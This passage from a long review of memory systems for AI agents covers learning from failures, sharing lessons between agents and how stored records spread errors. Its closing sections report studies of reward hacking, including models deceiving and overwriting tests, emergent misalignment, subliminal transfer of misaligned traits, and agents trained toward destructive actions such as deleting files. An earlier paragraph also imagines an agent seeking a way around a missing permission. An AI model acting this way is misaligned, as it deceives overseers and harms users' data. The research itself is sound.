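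These differences are small. The agent tried each of the 48 action tasks three times, so the lead for successes there is three attempts out of 144. The search tasks make up half of the overall score in the table, though there were only 28 of them. If every attempt counts equally, lessons from failures score 56.6%, all lessons 54.8% and lessons from successes 50.4%. This is reasonable evidence that an agent can learn something from failures, but hardly any evidence that it should ignore successes.

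Zhao and colleagues studied learning under much harder conditions. They gave each model tasks that it had already failed three times in a row, let it learn only from further failures and didn't tell it that it had failed. They used ten models and three systems for storing lessons, including ReasoningBank. The tasks involved simulated homes, customer service, websites and online shopping. After each update to the stored lessons, the agent retried the failed task, and at intervals the team tested it on new tasks.

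On the simulated websites, agents succeeded on 3.5–15.4% of the retries. Some of these retries might have succeeded even without a lesson. Most agents ended up no better at new tasks, and some got worse. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 11.1% of its retries on a discussion forum, but its success rate on new tasks there fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. That drop is only two tasks out of 27, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single result. Continuing for 800 household tasks didn't produce steady improvement either.

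In one of the exceptions, Qwen3.5-27B's score on new shopping tasks rose from 21.6 to 32.2 with SkillOpt, a system that revises a document of instructions. But SkillOpt keeps a revision only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks, so it had some information about what worked.

The agents often misunderstood why they had failed. Three people reviewed the lessons. In customer-service tasks, they judged that 53.2% of the updates Qwen3.5-27B made with ReasoningBank missed the real cause or gave the wrong one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a different system, the figure was 39.0%. In one household task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on a shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. The lesson drawn from this attempt was that the thorough search was a good approach to use in future tasks.

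Wrong lessons were only part of the problem. When the team kept only the lessons that people had checked, agents did slightly better at the original tasks in all five comparisons. But in four of the five, they still did no better on new tasks than they did without lessons. Many of the correct lessons applied only to the particular steps and conditions of the original task.

Zhao and colleagues then found that telling Qwen3.5-27B the official result of each attempt helped it a little, as did letting it take ten more actions to investigate a failure. Learning from successes helped more. However, the successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failures from tasks it had failed in all three. The tasks therefore differed in difficulty as well as outcome, and lessons from easier tasks may be more useful for a typical new task.

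The failure-only stores in the other two experiments also had no lessons from successes, so having successes to learn from can't be the whole explanation. The choice of tasks may matter more. If an agent can do most of a task, it may need to correct only one step, so a failure leaves few alternatives, as with the two repairs. But an agent that keeps failing may not have identified any step that works, which is more like choosing among 20 repairs or 59,049 sequences. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing lessons from failures on easier and harder tasks.

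### Saying what to do instead

A failed attempt is also a poor example to copy. When Ouyang and colleagues added failures to the three kinds of store compared earlier, only ReasoningBank clearly improved:

| What the store contains | Successes only | Successes and failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectories | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Workflows | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Lessons | 46.5% | 49.7% |

On these 187 tasks, the agent had two more successes with trajectories, four fewer with workflows and six more with lessons when failures were added. Trajectories and workflows show the agent what to do, so adding a failure may give it a bad example. ReasoningBank can turn the failure into a lesson about what to do instead.

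That advice is more reliable if someone has tried it. Ji and colleagues' system, Sentry, stores a lesson only after the agent has recovered from a failure. Each lesson describes both the problem and the repair, so it is partly a record of a success. When the team let Sentry store lessons without confirming that the agent had recovered, average reward on the shopping tasks fell from 0.468 to 0.343, and the share of AppWorld checks that the agent passed fell from 38.5% to 33.5%. This fits the elimination argument, since "restarting failed, but failing over worked" leaves fewer options to try than "restarting failed" alone.

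### When the agent sees the warning

An agent may also apply good advice at the wrong time. Advice to broaden a search, for example, is useful only if the search keeps finding nothing. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, an online shopping agent had several such rules in its instructions from the start. It found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

The rules came from ACE, a system that collects advice in a "playbook" and shows it to the agent throughout every task. Deleting the lessons about failures improved the agent's shopping, as the table of studies shows. On another set of web tasks, it raised the share of steps completed from 56.2% to 64.3%. But deleting a warning also removes it from the tasks where it would have helped. Sentry instead keeps its lessons hidden until the agent needs them:

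1. A monitor reads the agent's last five steps and looks for problems such as repeated actions or unsupported claims.
2. If it finds one, it shows the agent up to five lessons about that kind of problem.
3. It reads up to ten further steps to judge whether the agent has recovered, without seeing the task's reward.
4. If the agent has recovered, Sentry stores a new lesson.

To separate the effect of the lessons' timing from that of their content, the team gave two groups of agents the same fixed playbook. One group saw lessons only when the monitor detected a matching failure. The other group saw those lessons too, but could also see the whole playbook from the start.

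| Playbook | Shopping reward | Steps completed in other web tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.251 | 53.3% |
| Shown after a matching failure | 0.364 | 65.1% |
| Also visible throughout | 0.296 | 59.9% |

Keeping the playbook's warnings constantly in view reduced the agent's gain by about 60% in shopping and 44% in the other tasks, but the agent still did better than with no playbook.

The model had only 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might ignore irrelevant advice more easily. In Nakayashiki's experiment on chance failures, the models differed greatly in how often a lesson misled them. Allard and colleagues also kept lessons in view throughout each task, and their agent still benefited from failures. They showed it only 20 relevant lessons, each with the conditions for using it, which may have limited the harm.

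In a separate test, Ji and colleagues took 200 points where Sentry would intervene and continued each attempt twice, once with its advice and once without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem 60.5% of the time with the advice and 33.5% without it. The final score was better with advice in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101. This comparison is fairer than most logs allow because both continuations started from the same point, although the intervention included general instructions as well as lessons from the playbook.

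### Checking a lesson against its source

A lesson can also make an agent fail at a task it could already do. Lee and colleagues examined 355 such failures across five kinds of store. A language model traced 52% of them to a stored lesson or example that the agent had followed. The most common problem was that the stored advice was wrong.

WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system, lets the agent check lessons against their sources while it works, which Fang and colleagues' system leaves to people. Each lesson links to the full trajectory of the original attempt and to a summary of why that attempt succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the original records if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failure, or if one of its own actions fails.

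The team compared this with giving the agent the same lessons without the records. With or without the records, the agent did better on a crafting game and a set of simulated science experiments when its lessons came from failures than when they came from successes, and it did best with lessons from both. But when it had only lessons from failures and no records to check them against, it failed 9.3% of the crafting tasks and 9.4% of the science tasks that it normally solved without lessons. With the records, these rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%.

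The lessons didn't cause all of these failures, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Across the study's eight sets of tasks, an agent with no lessons failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks it normally solved when the team ran it again. With lessons from both successes and failures, the agent failed fewer of these tasks, averaging 6.5% without access to the records and 4.5% with it. Access to the records also raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2, but running the agent then cost 17% more per task.

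One of the crafting tasks shows how the links can help. A lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent without the records followed the wrong lesson and failed. The agent with the records opened the successful attempt, saw that the method had worked and used it. The elimination argument is vulnerable to mistaken explanations like the one in the wrong lesson, and here the record of a success corrected the mistake.

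The agent opened records more often on harder tasks. It did so in 44% of attempts at tasks it never solved without lessons, compared with 22% of attempts at those it always solved. When it opened a record, the record changed its plan in 43% of attempts, according to a panel of three language-model judges. But a record only shows what happened in the original attempt, so if no attempt in the store produced a working repair, following the links won't reveal one.

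## Does one agent's experience help a different agent?

If an agent's own store contains no working repair, another agent's store might. But a record doesn't always suit a reader that didn't write it. The reader may lack one of the writer's tools, as when the writer is an engineer who reseated a cable and the reader is an agent that can only type commands. It may not have permission to do what the writer did, such as wiping a machine. It may be too weak to carry out a plan that a stronger model found easy. Or it may work differently, so advice that suited the writer confuses it.

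It therefore helps to separate knowledge about the task from the habits of whoever did it. At the example company, failing over fixed 70% of severe faults and restarting fixed 40%. These rates describe the servers, so they should be useful to any agent that looks after them. The engineers also restarted in about 80% of all cases. That made some sense because most faults were mild, but it may also have been partly habit, which a new agent has no reason to copy.

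Most records mix the two. Even the 70% may partly reflect the engineers' skill.

### When borrowed experience does harm

Negative transfer means doing worse with borrowed experience than without it. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving small language models lessons drawn from their own attempts or from those of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The tests were two sets of mathematics problems (MATH500 and GSM8K) and two of programming problems (MBPP and HumanEval). The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the "comparison" rows show the paper's method, explained below.

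| Reader | Source of lessons | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Itself | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Larger model | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Comparison of the two | 67.0 | 87.4 | 57.6 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.4 | 73.0 | 37.0 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Itself | 29.2 | 63.2 | 47.1 | 42.7 |
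| Llama-3-8B | Larger model | 18.8 | 56.6 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Comparison of the two | 42.4 | 74.4 | 49.8 | 48.8 |

The larger model is better than both smaller models on all four tests, yet its lessons made the small Qwen model worse on two of them and the Llama model worse on three. Some of this may be chance. On HumanEval, the small Qwen model's score without lessons had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, so its 8.6-point fall isn't conclusive. The Llama model's falls of 8.6 and 16.4 points in mathematics are harder to attribute to chance. But it also lost almost 10 points on GSM8K with lessons from its own attempts, so not all of the harm comes from using another model's lessons.

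### Taking the writer's habits out of the record

One remedy is to rewrite every record in a common form. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn logs of past attempts into entries that describe the type of problem, the goal, the general solution steps and the circumstances. The entries came from about 7,500 general questions and 3,000 software tasks. In tests, an agent first attempted a task on its own. One helper program then searched the entries for similar workflows to improve the plan, and another looked for mistakes in the attempt and searched for advice on those steps. Neither received information on whether the first answer was right. The agent then tried again.

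For example, an agent had to calculate the distance between two atoms in a protein file. It used the first two lines that seemed to describe atoms, but those atoms belonged to the solvent around the protein. With rules from the store, it skipped the solvent lines and checked its result against known bond lengths.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require searching, reading files and using tools, Agent KB raised GPT-4.1's score from 55.2% to 61.2% and Claude 3.7's from 58.8% to 65.5%. The comparison is uneven because the agent with the store had two attempts and the agent without it had one. When Tang and colleagues kept the second attempt and the helpers but removed the search of the store, GPT-4.1 scored 57.6%, so the stored experience accounted for about six of the 165 questions. With raw logs in the store instead of rewritten entries, it scored 58.2%, one question better than with no search.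 This is some evidence that rewriting matters, though the difference is only a few questions.

An improved average can also hide negative transfer. With Agent KB, GPT-4.1 corrected 25 of its earlier errors but made 15 new ones. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, so the store may not have caused all 15 new errors.

Rewriting can remove the writer's file names and commands, but a single attempt doesn't show which of the writer's choices the task required. Chang and colleagues therefore compare attempts by different models at the same task:

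1. Several models attempt a training task with a known answer or an automatic test.
2. The system picks one attempt as the better example. This is the strongest model's attempt, unless that one failed and another succeeded.
3. A language model compares the better example with each of the others and writes rules about what to do and what to avoid.
4. The system labels each rule with the type of task and the two models involved.
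5. On a new task, a model receives rules for that type of task, but only from comparisons in which it took part.

In one probability problem, the worse attempt treated events as independent when they weren't, and the better one took the earlier events into account. The resulting rule later stopped an agent from making the same mistake on a different problem.

Two attempts can differ in style as well as substance, so the language model still has to identify which differences mattered. Knowing which attempt was better helps. On MBPP, the small Qwen model scored 57.6% with the normal method, 50.2% when the system picked at random which attempt to treat as better, and 52.9% when it swapped the better and worse attempts. All three scores beat the model's 47.9% without lessons, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on getting the comparison right.

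Not all of the benefit depends on a second model. When the small Qwen model's lessons came from comparing two of its own attempts, it scored 73.3% on HumanEval, almost as high as the 74.4% in the table. On MATH500 it scored 58.4%, well below 67.0%. The other model's experience therefore seems to have helped on MATH500 but hardly at all on HumanEval.

The labels prevent a new model from relying entirely on what others have done. It has taken part in no comparisons, so it receives no rules until it has attempted some of the training tasks.

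### Choosing records by whether they help

*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) leaves the writer's habits in the record and focuses on choosing the right record. The system stores successful trajectories from dozens of models, cut into overlapping pieces of up to five steps. It indexes each piece by the task, the preceding steps and what the writer saw at that moment, so a reader in a similar position can find it and see what the writer did next. At each step, a language model decides whether the reader needs a new piece.

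The team tested this with 34 models as readers. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the average success rate rose from 47.1% to 55.1%. On WebArena's websites, it rose from 18.2% to 20.5%, a gain of about two tasks out of 88.

Those searches used similarity alone, as ReasoningBank does. Kim and colleagues then trained a program to rank the results by how much they would help. For training data, they took attempts made without the store and resumed them from random points with one retrieved piece at a time. They labeled each piece with the change in the final score. The program predicts this change from 44 features, including the reader's identity and the writer's scores on public benchmarks.

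The best of three ranking methods raised success on ALFWorld to 64.3%. None of the three solved more WebArena tasks than the plain search, perhaps because they had only 290 labelled examples to learn from, compared with 3,550 for ALFWorld.

### Weighing others' results against one's own

An agent reading a lesson can also find out for itself whether the lesson suits it. In *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), each agent has its own store and also contributes to a shared one. Before adding a lesson to the shared store, the system looks for entries of the same kind (success or failure) with very similar wording. If it finds one, it merges the two. If it finds several, it merges the new lesson with the closest one only if that one is clearly closer than the next. A new lesson about failing over that is about equally similar to an entry on disk errors and one on network errors would therefore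 stay separate.

After a merge, the system still records each agent's results separately. Suppose the reader has used a lesson $n$ times and its scores on those tasks add up to $z$, while other agents have used it $N$ times with a total score of $Z$. The others' results give a starting estimate $p$, which the reader's own results then adjust:

$$p=\frac{Z+\kappa u_0}{N+\kappa},\qquad \text{estimate}=\frac{z+\kappa p}{n+\kappa}.$$

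Here $u_0$ is the estimate for a lesson that no agent has used, and $\kappa$ is the number of attempts that a starting estimate counts as. The ALFWorld tests used $u_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 2$.

Suppose other agents have followed the lesson "if the disk reports errors, fail over" eight times and succeeded six times. Their estimated success rate is $p=(6+1)/(8+2)=0.7$, and a reader that has never used the lesson starts with the same estimate. If the reader then succeeds only once in four attempts, perhaps because its spare machines are unreliable, its estimate falls to $(1+1.4)/(4+2)=0.4$. After 10 successes in 40 attempts, it would be about 0.27, close to the reader's own rate of 25%.

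With these settings, other agents' results never count for more than two of the reader's own attempts, even if they come from thousands of uses. Two unlucky failures by the reader would cut the estimate from 0.7 to 0.35. This could produce the hot stove effect, though the system also gives a bonus to lessons that agents have seldom used. The formula gives the same weight to every other agent's results, however little that agent resembles the reader. Like ReMe's deletion rule, it also penalises good advice about hard tasks.

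On GAIA's 301 test questions, XferAgent raised the score of GPT-5.6 Luna from 48.2% to 52.2%, or twelve more correct answers. Five other memory systems, including versions of Agent KB and ReasoningBank, scored between 41.9% and 47.5%, below the model with no memory. Li and colleagues adapted these systems to share experience between agents, so their original designers might have got better results. Still, the results suggest that a store that helped GPT-4.1 may not help a newer model. With an older open model, Qwen3-Next, XferAgent raised the score by two points and Agent KB by 1.3. On ALFWorld, XferAgent succeeded on 88.7% of tasks, compared with 84.7% without a memory, but Agent KB completed only one task fewer than XferAgent.

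GPT-5.6 Luna scored 46.8% with only its own experience, 50.8% with only shared experience and 52.2% with both. By these figures, other agents' experience was more useful than its own, although the paper concludes the opposite. But the agents were three copies of the same model with the same tools, and differed only in the difficulty of the questions they had practised on.

Such small differences may also be partly chance. In a separate test on 45 questions, agents received the same lessons regardless of the merging rule or the limit on how many shared lessons they could use, yet their accuracy varied by up to 11 points. The test therefore gives no evidence that cautious merging improves results.

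A further test did use agents in different frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some ran in smolagents and others in OWL. One smolagents agent received lessons from two, four or eight agents, half from each framework, and answered 60 new questions. Its accuracy, averaged across three levels of difficulty, was 40.4% with lessons from two agents, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. So adding experience from a mixed group at least didn't lower its accuracy. But the larger groups had also made more attempts (40, 80 and 160), and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of more experience, more agents and different frameworks.

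### Whether the writer needs to be stronger

Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between how much a reader gained and how far its writer's score exceeded its own on a general index of ability. The correlations were between 0.03 and 0.09. On ALFWorld, 51% of the writer–reader pairs showed a gain with the plain search and 61% with ranking.

Many pairs showed either no gain or a loss, but this doesn't prove that those writers were bad for those readers. The 274 tasks were divided among 34 readers in each of five runs, so each reader made only about 40 attempts with a given search method, and those attempts drew on many different writers. The noise from such small samples could also hide a modest advantage for strong writers.

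A weaker agent's experience seems able to help a stronger agent. Chang and colleagues drew lessons from comparing Qwen2.5-32B's attempts with those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the larger model's score on MATH500 rose from 63.8% to 73.8%. Lessons from its own attempts alone raised it to 69.6%. The larger model presumably learned to avoid some of the smaller model's mistakes. XferAgent's lessons for ALFWorld came from a 9-billion-parameter model's attempts and helped a 27-billion-parameter model, though the larger model rewrote the lessons first.

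A writer doesn't have to be a language model to be useful. About 78% of the pieces in the ALFWorld store came from a network that the benchmark's designers had trained for these tasks. Variety was useful too. Thirty-one of the 34 writers together contributed only 1.4% of the store, but they supplied 32% of the pieces that readers received.

The larger model's lessons may have hurt the small models in mathematics because they described reasoning that the small models couldn't carry out. ALFWorld's trajectories, by contrast, contain simple actions, such as opening a fridge, that every model reading them can copy. No experiment has compared the two kinds of record using the same models to write and read them.

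### Keeping users' constraints apart

Two agents that run on the same model may still need different advice if they work for different people. A procedure for writing a program may be useful to every employee, even if the variable names preferred by the employee it came from are not. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that shares procedures and reminders about which preferences to check, but stores each user's preferences separately. For example, a shared lesson about restarting servers might include a reminder to check when the user allows downtime. The agent would then look up the permitted hours in its own user's store, the only one it can search for preferences.

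The team compared ShareMem with a more open version that also showed agents other users' preferences, labeled by source, with instructions not to apply them. On MemoryCode, which tests whether agents follow coding instructions from earlier sessions, Gemma 4-26B scored 57.6 out of 100 with ShareMem and 50.1 with the open version. It scored 56.9 with only its own user's preferences and no stored procedures, so seeing other users' preferences lowered the score more than the procedures raised it. An audit of failed attempts confirmed that agents sometimes applied another user's preferences despite the labels. The drop was smaller with Qwen 3.6-27B, which scored 69.3 with ShareMem, 67.4 with the open version and 59.8 with only its own user's preferences.

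ShareMem also gives the clearest evidence on when other users' experience helps. On Mind2Web, which tests agents on recorded web pages, Qwen 3.6-27B got 36.9% of steps right with no memory, 43.1% with its own user's experience and 47.2% when it could also use other users' experience. No user in this test had earlier experience of the website in question. When the researchers reassigned the tasks so that users had experience of the right website for about half of them, the benefit of sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When users had such experience for almost every task, the benefit disappeared (−0.1 points).

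The benefit of sharing also depended on good records. The shared experience came from human demonstrations, and when Hu and colleagues replaced these with agents' own attempts, ShareMem's score fell by 5.9 points. The same change lowered the score of an agent that used only its own user's experience by 1.5 points. That 4.4-point difference is about as large as the whole benefit of sharing. Shared records were usually about the right website, so the agent lost more when they were wrong. A company whose agents write their own records could therefore gain much less from sharing than Hu and colleagues measured with human demonstrations, and a shared store can also pass on false lessons.

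### Different tools and permissions

None of these experiments measured what happens when the reader lacks a tool or permission that the writer had. In ALFWorld and WebArena, the models all had the same commands. Frameworks such as smolagents and OWL may offer different tools, but Li and colleagues didn't test the effect of a missing tool. Chang and colleagues leave differences in permissions and safety rules to future work.

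The example company could test this on spare machines by giving an agent lessons from engineers who failed over, but not permission to fail over. The agent might choose another remedy, ask an engineer for help, or waste time retrying the blocked command. It might also look for a way around the restriction, so the company should record any attempts to do so as well as the share of faults fixed.

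## Do shared records spread errors and bad behaviour?

An agent that follows a misleading record in a shared store may produce a new record with the same mistake, which may then mislead the next agent. The best measurements of this process come from agents that reuse their own records, but the process does not depend on who wrote the records.

### Copying the most similar case

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Each read one to four similar past cases before acting. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following.

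Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied mistakes. In a second, more convincing test on the driving task, the team kept the same past cases but replaced the agent's own stored paths with correct ones, and the agent did better straight away. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the two versions grew over time.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent working alone gets 20% of tasks wrong. With a store, it copies a past case on 80% of tasks and works alone on the rest. When it copies a correct case, it still makes a mistake 5% of the time. If it stores everything, its long-run error rate $x$ satisfies

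$$x=0.8\,[x+0.05(1-x)]+0.2\times0.2,$$

which gives 33%, worse than having no store. If a perfect check keeps wrong attempts out, the error rate falls to 8%. A check that catches only half of them gives about 13%.

The real agents followed a similar pattern. All of them started with 100 or 180 past cases. The figures are success rates:

| What the agent adds to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
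| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with unhelpful records deleted later | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

The method in the last row deletes records that have led to poor results, much as ReMe does. Xiong and colleagues think this helps mainly with a second problem, which they call misaligned experience replay. Some stored cases look similar to a new task but offer little guidance, so the agent's output differs a lot from the stored one. Deleting these cases makes room for better matches.

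How well deletion works depends on how accurately the records are judged. When the language model also decided what to delete, success fell from 37.0% to 34.0% in driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% in detecting attacks. The strict check compared each attempt with a known answer, which an agent in real use rarely has. In driving, the agent even did better with its original 180 cases than with a store that the language model had filtered.

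### False rules that return after deletion

Suppose the company's store contains the false rule "never fail over a database server". Agents that follow it restart database servers instead, and some of the restarts work. An engineer then notices the mistake and deletes the rule. But the store still contains records of many successful restarts and no fail-overs, so a model that reads these records to extract lessons may write the same rule again.

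Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Let $q$ be the chance that a new lesson draws on trajectories produced with a bad rule in view, $\alpha$ the chance that the new lesson is then bad too, and $\eta$ the chance that the store accepts it. A bad lesson enters the store by this route with probability

$$q\alpha\eta.$$

If the three chances are 50%, 40% and 80%, their product is 16% for each new lesson. Deleting the old rule leaves the trajectories in place, so $q$ stays high until newer records outnumber them. The company could lower $q$ faster by also setting aside the trajectories that the rule influenced, if it had recorded which rules each agent read.

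The evidence that shared records spread errors and bad behaviour in practice is still weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as bad if agents that had retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that hadn't. In most of six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. But a family of rules about difficult tasks would show the same pattern even if every rule were correct, and they don't claim to have shown a causal effect.

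Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps only trajectories and outcomes. For each task, it either shows the agent similar past attempts or has a model write fresh advice from them, depending on what has worked on similar tasks. It discards the advice afterwards. The team tested this on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments with three models, after ten rounds of learning:

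| What the agent keeps | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Trajectories and outcomes, with temporary advice | 59.9% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Trajectories and written rules | 49.3% |
| Written rules only | 49.0% |

An agent with no store averaged about 41%, so even the written rules were better than nothing.

In a more direct test, the team changed only whether the system kept the advice for later tasks or threw it away. Throwing it away raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%, and a stronger model's from 92.7% to 96.0%. Keeping the advice therefore did harm, but this may have been because old advice suited the new tasks badly, not because false rules were returning. ReasoningBank's lessons, by contrast, did better than whole trajectories, so written lessons aren't always worse. Wang's agents revised their rules over ten rounds, which may have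 given errors more time to build up.

Anti-Persistence doesn't completely break the cycle either. Bad temporary advice still affects what the agent does, and the resulting trajectory stays in the store.

### Information cascades

A group can settle on the wrong answer even if every agent in it reasons well. Suppose a new kind of fault has two possible remedies, only one of which works, and each agent can run a test that points to the right one 70% of the time. The agents act in turn, and each sees which remedies the earlier agents chose, but not their test results or whether the repairs worked. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent goes by its own test.

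The first two agents both choose the wrong remedy in $0.3\times0.3=9\%$ of cases. If the third agent's test then points to the right remedy, the agent has one test result against two. The odds are 7 to 3 that the earlier agents are right, so it sensibly ignores its own test and follows them. The fourth agent learns nothing from this choice, because the third would have made it whatever its test showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also follows the first two, as does every agent after it. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an information cascade in 1992.

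The first two agents are both right in 49% of cases. In the other 42% they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third agent effectively starts again. The group therefore ends up in a wrong cascade with probability

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.49}\approx15.5\%,$$

however many agents join it. If just eleven agents pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 7.8% of the time. A store with a thousand matching entries may thus contain less evidence than one with eleven independent test results.

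A cascade is also easy to stop, because it rests on so little evidence. If one agent in a wrong cascade publishes a test result that contradicts the others, the next agent whose test also contradicts them has two results on each side and follows its own result. Recording whether each repair worked would help even more. The company's agents should therefore record their observations separately from their decisions, much as WikiTrace links each lesson to its evidence.

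### Rogers' paradox

Copied knowledge can also become outdated. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model in which copying spreads through a population without raising its average success.

Suppose the best remedy for a fault has a 10% chance of changing each month. Some agents test the remedies themselves. They always find the best one, which is worth 1, but testing costs 0.3, so they score 0.7. The others copy whatever a randomly chosen agent used the month before, which costs nothing. If a share $q$ of the agents are copiers, a copier's chance $x$ of having the right remedy settles at

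$$x=0.9\,[(1-q)+qx].$$

The 0.9 is the chance that the best remedy hasn't changed. The part in brackets is the chance that the agent being copied had the right one. This chance is 1 for a tester and $x$ for another copier.

When copiers are rare, they score almost 0.9, so other agents gain by becoming copiers. As more agents switch, copiers increasingly copy each other and their remedies are more often out of date. Once 74% of agents are copiers, $x$ has fallen to 0.7 and nobody gains by switching. The average score is then 0.7, the same as if nobody had ever copied.

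Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that this paradox disappears if copying also makes an agent's own learning easier or more accurate. For example, each agent could copy first and run its own tests only if the copied remedy failed. Everyone would then have the right remedy by the end of each month, so 90% of copied remedies would work and only 10% of agents would need to test. The average score would be 0.97, before subtracting anything for checking and for failed first attempts. But agents would have to notice when a copied remedy has failed, and those that report false successes might not.

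The paradox also assumes that each agent does whatever is best for itself. A company that runs all the agents can choose how many test and how many copy. If it had half of them test and half copy, the average would be about 0.76. It would have to stop the testers from switching, since each of them could do better by copying.

### Descriptions and examples of misconduct

Besides honest mistakes, a store or training set may contain records of agents that cheated or caused damage, and these records could teach other agents to do the same.

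In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models pick up bad behaviour from documents that discuss it but don't demonstrate it. Their paper, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, studies models that get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The team wrote two sets of fictional documents, one claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often does this and the other that it never does. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their code. Further training of the usual kind removed the most serious behaviour, but some subtler effects remained.

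The experiment doesn't show that companies should keep incident reports out of training data. Its documents made claims about the model itself, which may affect the model's behaviour more than a report on another agent would. An incident report can also describe what the agent should have done.

Examples of misconduct can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the task they come from. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment.

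### Traits hidden in harmless data

A 2025 paper by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues suggested that deleting every bad example before training may not be enough to stop bad behaviour from spreading. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers from its answers and trained a "student" copy of the same model on them. The student then often named the owl as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning, and found that it could also transmit misaligned behaviour.

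Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but found that it varied. In their strongest example, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that admired a certain politician named that politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. The effect also appeared, more weakly, when the teacher wrote chess moves. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect, and for some animals the student's preference fell.

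Inspecting the data might not reveal the problem. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, while guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary language can pass on traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested five traits using faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and only two passed on strongly.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a particular way of training. LoRA is a cheap method that freezes a model's original weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

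$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits its complexity. In the experiments, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

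This makes accidental transmission look less likely, but companies do use LoRA, and students usually run with a standard prompt. Cloud's team also found its strongest and most consistent effects through OpenAI's training service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test whether their explanation applies there.

A trait could also pass down a long chain of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B that learned from numbers the previous generation produced. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%, a fall of about 10% per generation. The trait faded, whereas the errors in Xiong's driving agent built up. However, the team chose two of its three starting models because most of their output passed the filter,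 so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation model never mentioned owls. But its internal activity had still shifted in the same direction as the teacher's, and adding a similar shift to the original model made it mention owls. A behavioural test that uses only one prompt can therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

It may be possible to prevent subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new tasks tested, but also describes a method that identified and prevented it without making the student models worse at their tasks.

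### Agents trained on cleaned trajectories

A love of owls is harmless, but a habit of deleting files isn't. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether such a habit survives cleaning:

1. They trained a teacher to choose destructive actions, such as deleting a file or closing an account.
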